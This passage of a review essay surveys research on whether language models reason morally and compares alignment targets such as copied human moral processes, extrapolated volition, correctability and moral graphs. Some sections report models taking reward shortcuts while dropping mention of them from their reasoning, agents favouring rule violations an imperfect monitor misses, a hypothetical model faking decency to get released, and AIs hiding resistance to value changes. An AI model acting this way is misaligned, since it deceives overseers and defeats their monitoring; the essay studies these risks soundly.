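| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

86% of the responses were at the top two stages, compared with about 20% of people. Model size made little difference, and even Ministral 8B, the smallest, averaged 5.17. Each model stayed at about the same stage across dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They suggest that alignment training teaches models how mature moral reasoning sounds, without the development that leads people to it.

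The models clearly write like people at Kohlberg's highest stages, but it is hard to conclude more than that from this study. Three AI judges rated the stages, and no human checked their ratings. The judges' averages were similar, from 5.35 to 5.47, but the judges may share a bias toward language about rights and dignity. The dilemmas are also among the most discussed in the world, and people who publish on them tend to argue from principles.

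A model could stay at one stage and still be responding to each problem. A philosopher who argued carefully from people's rights in all six dilemmas would be scored at the same stage each time, even though the six arguments were different. Kohlberg expected people to reason at about the same stage from one dilemma to the next.

Kasat and colleagues also measure how far each model's distribution of stages is from the human one, on a scale where 0 means identical, but the distances they report seem inconsistent. One caption gives a range of about 0.20 to 0.76, while another puts every model above 0.60, with an average of 0.71. The percentages in the table give about 0.36 for all the models together, although individual models could be further away. The human baseline is also uncertain, because one of its sources is the Moral Machine experiment, which collected people's choices about self-driving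 cars and did not measure Kohlberg's stages.

A coding model was meant to test the role of alignment training, since it had received less training on moral questions. It used a sparser moral vocabulary, but its average stage was 5.33. Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of similar size from the same company, had the lowest average of all, at 5.00, which is the opposite of what the ventriloquism account predicts.

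Potentially the most important finding is that a few models, notably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave reasons that sounded like stage 5 or 6 but made choices that seemed to fit stage 3 or 4. In most models, the reasons and choices matched. The finding depends on a judgement about which choices belong to which stage, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. The mismatch would be clearer if a model argued that life matters more than property, then advised Heinz to let his wife die.

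Kasat and colleagues say that behaviour alone cannot settle whether models reason morally, and that their own explanation would need evidence from inside the models. They also suggest a better behavioural test, using pairs of dilemmas in which the grandest-sounding answer is wrong.

### What models can list and defend

Other researchers think the pessimism comes largely from how people test the models. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, including Sydney Levine, 2025) collected 1,000 dilemmas. For each one, human experts wrote a rubric listing the points a good analysis should cover. Leading models earned only about 60 to 75% of the marks.

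Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the models and the experts had different tasks. An expert writing a rubric tries to list everything relevant, whereas a model answering a question picks what seems most useful. They therefore asked models to write rubrics too, and used an AI judge to check how much of each expert's rubric the model's rubric contained. These are some of the results for 100 dilemmas:

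| Model | Share of expert's rubric in model's rubric | Score for ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Across 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points found only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 found only in the experts'. They counted a point only if a measure of textual similarity and an AI judge both marked it as unique, and they chose dilemmas where the experts seemed to have the most unique points. They found that 44% of the experts' rubrics broke *MoReBench*'s requirement that the points be general. Rewriting those rubrics raised the models' original scores by 18.4 points on average.

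This is good evidence that models know which considerations bear on a moral problem, and that the earlier scores understated this knowledge. But the small models' results suggest a limit to what the test measures. Mistral 7B, released in 2023, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at listing the experts' points but much worse at answering the question. Either listing the points is easy or the judge was generous. Zhu and Lazar distinguish knowing the considerations from organising them into a sound answer, which they think needs better training.

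Low scores can also come from a test's design rather than a lack of moral reasoning. RIET Lab gave twelve leading models a small test of applying a moral principle to a case, and traced much of their poor performance to the required output format and its own framing of the task.

A more demanding test is whether a model can defend what it says. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 dilemmas in which no option was clearly better. An AI judge identified the type of argument each model had used, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule, and asked the model the standard questions about that type of argument. Two AI judges then scored the replies, and the researchers reviewed cases where the judges disagreed about whether a defence had failed. All the models scored well above the minimum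 on every measure.

Henselmans and colleagues ran the test separately on the reasoning a model wrote before its verdict and on the justification it gave afterwards, though for two of the models they could see only a summary of the reasoning. The reasoning did better than the justification, but for every model they could compare, the two used different types of argument in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. This may be harmless, since someone can have two good arguments for one conclusion, but it makes a model's justification an unreliable guide even to its own written reasoning. A good justification also doesn't show what produced the verdict, since a skilled debater can defend a position chosen by tossing a coin.

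### The same case in different words

If a model decides by weighing the relevant considerations, its decision should stay the same when a case is reworded without changing those considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested this on nine models acting as agents. In one scenario, the agent detects a chemical leak and must choose between intervening at once and obeying an instruction to wait for legal review. In another, it decides whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a financial company's customer wants a direct answer about data policies, but the agent is supposed to send a link.

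The researchers wrote each scenario in five ways and at five levels of seriousness, keeping the relevant facts and figures the same across the five wordings. They ran each version 100 times and did not treat either choice as correct. They looked instead for four properties:

- **Stability:** the verdict stays the same when only the wording changes.
- **Monotonicity:** as the stakes rise, the verdict moves in one direction or stays put.
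- **Decisiveness:** the agent usually makes the same choice when it meets the same case again.
- **Pareto viability:** when everyone affected wants the same option and those in charge allow it, the agent takes it.

No model had all four properties in all three scenarios. In the worst case, changing only the wording reduced how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a particular choice by 99 percentage points, from almost always to almost never. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case. Doing well in one scenario didn't predict doing well in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 on the chemical leak but 0.21 on the data policies.

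The models also showed sensible behaviour in the same experiment. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, the verdicts moved steadily with the stakes or stayed about the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan 96% of the time when it cost a trivial amount extra, and 2% of the time when it cost half the customer's pension. The 99-point shift was the largest of 135 comparisons. Such shifts are most likely near the point where a model's verdict switches, because even a slight effect of the wording can change the verdict in nearly every run.

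The overall score is the geometric mean of the four properties, so a model can score well despite serious faults. On the data policies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of the best overall scores, 0.81, but its Pareto viability was only 0.43. This means it chose the agreed option about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It favored openness so strongly that it gave out details even after the legal team had warned that they contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

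Libert and colleagues conclude that aligning current agents may not yet be possible, because the agents have no settled policy to adjust. That conclusion seems too strong for a study of three scripted scenarios with a forced choice, but the results do show that a model's answer to one wording of a case is a poor basis for judging the model.

Consistency is an awkward standard for someone trying to copy a human process. In the chemical leak case, several models scored close to the maximum for consistency by doing what the engineer asked however bad the leak was, unless the situation clearly settled the matter. A very simple rule could do the same. People's moral judgements change with the wording and order of the cases, so a faithful copy of a person might fail the test. The experiment had no human participants for comparison.

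*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes applying the same idea to an earlier step by testing whether a model identifies the same moral features of a case when irrelevant details change. This would also reduce dependence on AI judges, because nobody would have to decide whether each answer is correct.

### When training changes what a model writes

Developers could try to verify a copied process by reading a model's extended reasoning, but a mistake at Google shows how this can fail. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) also reached the model's written reasoning.

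Over the course of training, the model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often in its reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused it to stop discussing them in the other run. It is less clear that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, which can also happen in ordinary training.

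Training that changes a model's visible reasoning therefore need not change whatever produces its behaviour. A developer who rewarded a model for writing about other people's interests might likewise get more such writing without changing its decisions. However, the penalised model had mentioned nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts before the penalty took effect, so its reasoning was quite informative until then. Training on written reasoning makes it weaker evidence of how a model decides, so developers who want to use it as evidence have a strong reason to avoid such training. This is a difficulty for methods such as An and Du's, which reward the reasoning directly.

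Training may teach a model to make excuses for breaking rules even if nobody scores its reasoning. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that gains reward for completing a task and loses some if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose that keeping the rule earns 6 on average, while breaking it earns 10 but carries a 20% chance of a penalty of 15. Breaking the rule is then worth 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 7 on average, so training favours it. Baum argues that training can then also favour reasoning that excuses the violation, because such reasoning leads to actions that earn more reward. The model may still explain the rule correctly when asked.

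Some models also have considerable control over what they write. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini models generally score higher than OpenAI's on a test of this ability. Future models may also do more of their thinking outside the text. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post from September 2026, discusses a news report that OpenAI is using a technique called recurrent depth, which could make written reasoning less revealing. The news report said this had not yet been a problem in practice.

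### Looking for the process itself

Researchers can learn something about a model's motives without looking inside it, by changing what it believes and watching what it does. *Why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses this approach to investigate why models take shortcuts. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro took one depended on its beliefs about who was watching, how capable the grader was and whether partial success would earn points. A crude habit would not vary with these beliefs. The same method could test whether a model stays honest when it believes that nobody will ever discover a lie.

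Comparing stages of training can show where a behaviour came from. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour seems to come from pre-training combined with fine-tuning on examples, not from reinforcement learning. The paper warns that this may not hold for other models. The finding also does little to explain how the behaviour works once the model has it.

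Interpretability research tries to answer that question by studying the activity inside a network. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model uses virtual bargaining in the case of the house painted blue. The developer would first look for a pattern of activity that represents whether the neighbour would agree. Since a model can represent a fact without using it, the developer would then have to alter the pattern, leaving the rest of the case alone, and see whether the verdict changed. If the verdict changed when the neighbour's consent did, but not when the total benefit did, that would be good evidence of something like bargaining.

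Henselmans and colleagues note that interpretability researchers have traced some causal links between internal representations in smaller models, but can't yet do so reliably enough to confirm that a model's verdict rests on the morally relevant considerations. A model may also represent consent in several places, so that altering one representation has no effect, or it may use different methods for different cases.

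Even with better tools, a developer could check a copy only against a description of the original, and psychologists still disagree about whether people judge the blue house case by imagining a bargain, applying a rule about compensation or weighing consequences. A student in the Stanford class asked whether people could prove their own moral competence if they had to meet the standard that Haas and colleagues set for models. Nobody can trace a human verdict through the brain in that detail either. But psychologists can change one fact at a time, as Levine and colleagues did when they varied the neighbour's share of the money, and developers can already give models the same cases in many different wordings.

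## Whether copying the process would be safer than copying the answers

Suppose that developers could copy the human moral process and verify the copy. It would still be an open question whether the result was safer than a system trained on human answers. The case for thinking so rests on five premises:

1. Recorded human answers do not settle new cases.
2. The human process handles new cases tolerably well.
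3. People understand that process well enough to build it.
4. The process would give similar results in a machine, whose body, history, speed and power differ from a person's.
5. Those results are worth having.

Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 33% chance. Copying answers requires less theory, since nobody has to know how people reached them, but it relies more on the answers covering future situations.

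### Cases that nobody has judged

If an AI system borrows money and then makes two copies of itself, each copy might owe the whole debt, each might owe half, or only the original might owe anything. All three rules fit every past verdict about debt, because human debtors can't copy themselves. Recorded verdicts therefore leave new cases open. In practice, though, a model trained on human text can also draw on the reasons people give, and training on reasons can change behaviour in situations quite unlike the training examples.

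Moral change is a harder test for recorded answers. A record of Western opinion in 1800 would contain many defences of slavery and fewer attacks on it, although Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, had petitioned against it as early as 1688. A model that weighted each opinion equally would mostly produce answers that defend slavery. Edelman and colleagues add that a ranking of preferences can't show whether a society that rejects slavery has improved or just changed its tastes, because the ranking leaves out the principles that support the change.

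But the divided debtor is a hard case for the human process too. Many people would have no firm intuition about it, and those who did might well disagree. As cases get stranger, the record helps less, and there is also less evidence that human moral thinking handles them well.

### How well people have handled new cases

John Newton captained slave ships in the early 1750s, after a religious conversion. He left the sea in 1754, became a clergyman and wrote "Amazing Grace", but he did not publish his attack on the slave trade until 1788. There is no sign that he lacked sympathy, a conscience or the ability to reason. The same moral psychology allowed him to run slave ships and later to condemn the trade in public.

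A defender of the process can say that it eventually led people to reject slavery, but this didn't happen only through Newton's own thinking. Campaigners argued with people like him, former slaves published accounts of their lives, and enslaved people in Haiti overthrew their masters. An engineer who copies one person's moral psychology leaves out the people who object to being harmed. The change also hasn't always been in one direction. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a Pennsylvania convention that voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote.

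The process also produces very different people. By strict clinical criteria, roughly 1% of adults are psychopaths, who may understand other people's distress but care little about it. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) mention sociopaths and sadists as one reason to doubt that human preferences are the right target. They think humanity's moral record suggests that an AI aligned with those preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one.

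This variation is more dangerous in software. In a town of 10,000 people, about 100 might be psychopaths, and the other 9,900 can restrain them. If a developer trains one model and runs 10,000 copies of it, they all have the same character. If the process was reproduced faithfully and went wrong as often as it does in people, there would be a 1% chance that all 10,000 were psychopaths. The developer could test several models and release the best, but a psychopathic model that wanted to be released would give the answers a decent person would give.

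### The same process in a different kind of agent

Pope argues for copying the process because nobody can list everything that matters in human values. That is a good reason to distrust a list, but nobody can list everything that matters in the process either, so a copy might also leave out something important. Byrnes's reward circuits are hypotheses, and nobody knows how much depends on having a body or on growing up among equals. Recorded answers could serve as a check, since a copied process that approved of robbing widows would clearly have gone wrong. However, developers who kept adjusting the process until it gave the recorded answers would gradually make those answers the target again.

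Even a machine that copied the process exactly would have different experiences from a person's. If it thought a thousand times as fast as Newton, it could do his 34 years of rethinking in 12 days. But the campaigners and former slaves would still speak at human speed, so the machine would do nearly all its reflecting alone. It might also become much more powerful than the people around it, and the pressures that keep people fair work best among near equals.

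Some human traits, such as the taste for dominance, would be dangerous in a machine even if they carried over perfectly. The discussion of *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* includes a less obvious example. Most people endorse a right not to be killed, for everyone but especially for themselves. The author wants an AI that endorses this right for all humans and doesn't claim it for itself. Hardly any human upbringing produces a person who thinks that way.

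### Whether evolution discredits our values

Dale and Saad explain evolutionary debunking arguments with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true (one baobab species is native to Australia), but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In these arguments, natural selection corresponds to the pill.

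The argument is that natural selection strongly shaped our values but does not track moral truth, so we have no good reason to think our values are correct. It doesn't apply to eyesight, because an ancestor who misjudged the distance to a cliff edge was likely to die. But an ancestor who felt that she ought to care for her children left more descendants whether or not the feeling was correct. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that it would therefore be an extraordinary coincidence if evolved values matched moral truths that exist independently of us. Joyce argued in the same year that an inborn capacity for moral thinking evolved because it helped people cooperate. If we can explain our moral beliefs this way without appealing to moral truths, the beliefs are not evidence for such truths.

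In the most ambitious version of the argument, people can't make a reasonable guess at the right values, and the alignment problem has no solution that anyone could recognise. Telling an AI to follow whatever the true morality is wouldn't avoid this problem, because deciding to give that instruction is itself a value judgement by an evolved mind. Dale and Saad consider such sweeping arguments arguably the least plausible, because rejecting an argument may be more reasonable than giving up most of one's beliefs.

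More limited arguments are harder to dismiss. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think evolution discredits egoism but not impartial concern for everyone's welfare, which selection is unlikely to have favoured. François Jaquet argues that people rank humans above other animals because of an evolved tribalism. Dale and Saad imagine a similar bias against digital minds, with which our ancestors never could have cooperated. If that bias led people to deny such minds any say in what AI systems should value, the exclusion might be no better justified than the belief about baobabs.

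Debunkers doubt our values because of how those values evolved. This doesn't favour copying answers over copying the process, because people's recorded answers come from the same evolved minds. But the objection is more awkward for those who want to copy the process, since they would trust an AI's values because they arose the way ours did.

Street's own response is constructivism, the view that moral facts are whatever a procedure such as careful reflection would construct from people's actual attitudes. Learning where etiquette came from doesn't show that our table manners are mistaken, because people's attitudes make manners correct. If morality is similar, a different evolutionary history would have produced different moral facts, but that doesn't undermine ours. This view best suits someone who wants to copy the process.

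Dale and Saad doubt that constructivism solves the problem. Constructivism is a claim about what morality is, and evolved minds came up with it. It also leaves particular beliefs open to doubt. Someone might think that wasting food is always wrong, but give up this belief on learning why people evolved to feel that way. Under constructivism, the belief would then be false. The theory also doesn't settle whose attitudes count. If each agent's own attitudes determine what is right for it, a machine with slightly miscopied drives would make no moral mistake by acting on them.

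An AI might also apply the argument to itself. It would know that humans chose its values, often for reasons unrelated to moral truth, and it might react like a child who leaves a strict religious home and starts to question what their parents taught. It would not learn how to respond by being trained to imitate people, since most people have never considered debunking arguments, and the philosophers who have considered them disagree about how to respond. Dale and Saad conclude that an AI should err towards changing its values too little. Its overseers can correct too much caution later, but they may be unable to correct a powerful AI that has abandoned good values.

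### From what people do to what machines ought to do

Kim and colleagues raise a more general problem that does not depend on evolution. A valid argument for a moral conclusion needs at least one moral premise, so "few people tell the truth" does not by itself imply that lying is ethical. They call leaving out that premise the naturalistic fallacy, a term from the philosopher G. E. Moore.

They distinguish between two kinds of value alignment. *Mimetic* alignment imitates what people do, say or prefer. *Anchored* alignment ties a machine's behaviour to values that are worth having for their own sake, such as honesty or fairness. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would be honest except in the usual cases, such as lying to a murderer. To show the danger of imitation, they cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon repeated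 racist and misogynistic abuse. They also describe a robot wheelchair that did better by copying pedestrians who kept to the right, but warn that it would have learned to jostle people on a crowded New York street.

The obvious repair is to add the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues accept that this makes the argument valid but think the premise is false, because people cheat and don't even want one another to have all the values they observe. The objection also applies to copying the process, though someone who does this can say that Tay copied only behaviour. "People come to their morals in this way" is as much a description as "people behave in this way", so it needs its own premise that machines ought to value what the process produces.

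Philosophers can defend such a premise in different ways. Moral realists, who believe that moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes, can treat human judgement like a thermometer, which measures the temperature without determining it. Copying that judgement would then make sense if it is fairly accurate, which the debunkers deny. Constructivists can say that reflection determines what is right, so no accuracy is needed, but they then have to defend choosing one kind of reflection over another.

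Anchoring doesn't avoid these questions. Kim and colleagues suggest a rule that a person's reasons for acting must still make sense if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. A shoplifter who steals because he can get away with it fails this test, since shops would tighten security if everyone did the same, and he could no longer get away with it. The rule doesn't depend on a survey, but people had to judge it to be the right rule, using minds shaped by evolution and education. Kim and colleagues favour a hybrid, in which ethical theory supplies the rule and observation of people helps to supply the facts.

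### Keeping sympathy and dropping spite

People who defend copying a flawed process usually argue that nobody has to copy its flaws. Byrnes, for example, would copy sympathy and leave out spite. He is using a moral standard to make that choice, which is easy to overlook because almost everyone would agree with him about spite.

Other choices are less obvious. Sympathy tends to favour people who are nearby or similar to us, and neglects large numbers of strangers. Meanwhile, an abolitionist who enjoyed enraging slave owners may have kept going longer than one who found their anger painful. Loyalty, partiality towards one's children and the desire for status all do both good and harm. Someone has to decide how much of each to keep, because a list of evolved drives doesn't specify the right amounts.

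Another form of selective copying starts with an idealised person, who is calm, well informed and free of bias. Edelman and colleagues object that this brings in standards from outside, because someone has to decide what counts as full information and which conditions distort judgement. For example, a person who watches animals die in a slaughterhouse may give up meat, whereas a person who works there for a year may stop minding. Both now know more, and the theory doesn't determine whose judgement to follow.

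Perhaps the process can supply its own standard for which values to keep. People often use some of their values to criticise their other values, and in the evolutionary psychology proposal this capacity for reflection is also an evolved adaptation. Developers could keep whatever reflective people would keep. This works fairly well for spite and sympathy, since many people who take pleasure in a rival's failure wish they didn't, and hardly anybody wants to lose the ability to sympathise.

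Reflection works less well when a person's values are more evenly matched. Suppose a woman believes that everyone's interests count equally, and also that she should save her own child before two strangers. She can become consistent by giving up either belief, and which one she gives up may depend on which she thinks about first, or whom she talks to. Reflection can remove much of what a person already half disapproves of, but its results depend on the values they start with, and a sadist might reflect for years and still endorse cruelty.

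A constructivist can accept this dependence, but a realist needs a reason to think that reflection leads towards the truth. The best one is that reflection has helped to end practices like slavery. This is evidence, but it is partly circular, because the people who count these changes as progress were shaped by them.

### Extrapolating everyone's wishes

The best-known attempt to build an alignment target from reflection is coherent extrapolated volition. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred what he asked for wouldn't help him. In another example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky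 would not count the murder as part of what Fred wants. He contrasts the "human", what we are, with the "humane", what we wish we were.

An AI following this proposal would make such corrections for all of humanity and act only where the corrected wishes agree. It would consider how strong the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

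This target is process-based in an unusual way, because the AI would predict human moral reflection instead of having human motives itself. Developers would still have to make it care about the prediction, but it wouldn't need to have grown up like a human or to stay humane once it became powerful. The plan is also explicitly meant to allow for moral change. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* illustrates this with the example of ancient Greeks inventing superintelligence. If they had programmed in their own values, the article suggests, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle. They would have done better to ask for what they would want after learning and arguing much more.

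Someone still has to define "learning and arguing much more". Yudkowsky calls his proposal an initial dynamic, meaning a first definition of reflection that could later rewrite itself, and says that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." He acknowledges that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones. So the programmers' first choice could make a permanent difference.

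Variation between people causes trouble as well. Arbital describes a problem, raised by Thomas Cederborg, with one way of combining everyone's wishes, in which people's representatives bargain and a randomly chosen one takes over if they fail to agree. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer. Everyone else would gain 1 if an ordinary person took over and lose 100 if one of these people did. Failing to agree would then be worth

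0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to each ordinary person. That is worse than a deal that gives them nothing, so the 1% could demand nearly the whole future. The article concludes that the bargaining must not start from a random dictator, but this is another choice that the designers have to get right.

It also considers the possibility that 90% of people would, on full reflection, be happy to own artificial people as slaves. It suggests discarding the result if it conflicts with the extrapolated wishes of the people who built the AI. The AI would then repeat the extrapolation without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. Those excluded would have little reason to complain about not being consulted, since they would have ignored others too. This is a clever reply, but the designers would again be using their own moral standard to choose which parts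 of human nature count.

### Leaving the decision to people

A more modest target is for an AI to do what its operators intend, which Paul Christiano calls intent alignment, and to accept correction from them. This target requires no theory of where morality comes from. When the AI meets a new case, such as who owes a person's debts after their mind is copied, it can ask people. They still use the human process to answer, with their own bodies, friends and critics.

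The weakness of an obedient AI is that its results are only as good as the people instructing it. It would have served a slave owner faithfully. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives a less extreme example, in which rival political parties each have an AI that does exactly what they ask. Competition could push both parties towards campaigns so persuasive that voters lose the ability to judge what is true, although neither party intended this.

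Dale and Saad still think correction is the most promising addition to current training methods. For instance, an AI could learn to ask for approval before any high-stakes action, which is much easier to demonstrate than the right response to a debunking argument. But an AI with almost any values has a reason to stop people from changing them, and punishing visible resistance might only teach it to hide its resistance.

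### Asking people which values are wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues propose a different target, a *moral graph*. They tested the method on 500 people, chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked a difficult question for a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what they would pay attention to in answering it. The interview was meant to get past slogans, so someone who started with "pro-choice" might end up with a card about helping the girl make her own decision without pushing any agenda.

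GPT-4 also wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants voted on whether the person in the story had become wiser. A new value counts as wiser if it makes the old one unnecessary, either by capturing what was important about the old value or by balancing it against something else. The votes produced a network of 85 values joined by 100 such judgements. A value ranks highly if people judge it wiser than other highly ranked values, much as Google's original algorithm ranked web pages.

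Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place, even if others had voted that a different value was wiser. One value common among women who had considered an abortion rose towards the top as more judgements came in, although nobody had labelled these women as experts. Participants were about as likely to pick values that came from a different question (38.3%) as from their own (38.2%). The researchers take this as a sign that the values apply to new cases, though it could also mean that some are rather vague.

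The graph records steps of moral learning as well as opinions, so it falls between copying the answers and copying the process. It is also easier to inspect than an extrapolated volition, which Klingefjord and colleagues criticise for treating people as black boxes. But they had not yet trained a model on the graph, and they say the method may do poorly where no human has become wise. GPT-4 also wrote the stories so that each change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, which may have influenced the votes.

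The method depends most on who takes part. Women who had faced a decision about abortion could influence the graph because they were in the sample. If the delegates in Pennsylvania had made a graph, the people they were voting to exclude would not have contributed to it.

| Target | What decides a new case | What developers need to know | Who sets the moral standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied process | The machine's own judgement | How human morality works | Whoever selects the parts to copy |
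| Extrapolated volition | A prediction of what people would want | How to predict people's reflection | Whoever defines reflection |
| Instructions and correction | The people in charge | How to keep an AI correctable | The people in charge |
| Moral graph | The most relevant recorded value | How to interview people, and which people | The participants |

### Combinations

Few defenders of these targets want to use one alone. Arbital treats extrapolated volition as far too difficult for a first superhuman AI, and recommends starting with a system that carries out limited tasks and saving extrapolation for a later one. Agreeing on extrapolation in advance is attractive partly because people who disagree about morality might accept a common method before anyone knows what results it will produce.

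Copied drives could also be combined with human correction. A machine with some sympathy might do less harm when its instructions were bad, and its overseers could step in if the sympathy were misdirected. Sympathy and obedience can conflict, though, because an AI that cares strongly about someone has a reason to disobey an order to hurt them. Developers would have to decide in advance which should take priority, even though the safer choice depends on whether the AI or its overseers are wrong.

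Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with deliberately different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. They suggest an early test with three copies of GPT-4, one trained to respond as a utilitarian, one as a deontologist and one as a believer in common-sense morality. The experimenters would show them fabricated evidence that evolution explains away the belief that early death is bad, then ask whether to kill a person for a slightly larger budget. If action required unanimity, the parliament would pass the test as long as one member voted against the killing.

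The members of such a parliament could also have different alignment targets. One might have copied social drives, another might consult a moral graph, and a human could hold a veto. Their disagreements would reveal many mistakes, but not those that all the members had learned from the same human record. The arrangement also suits only decisions that can wait. Dale and Saad point out that it is much less appealing in combat or on a motorway, where doing nothing may be the most dangerous option.
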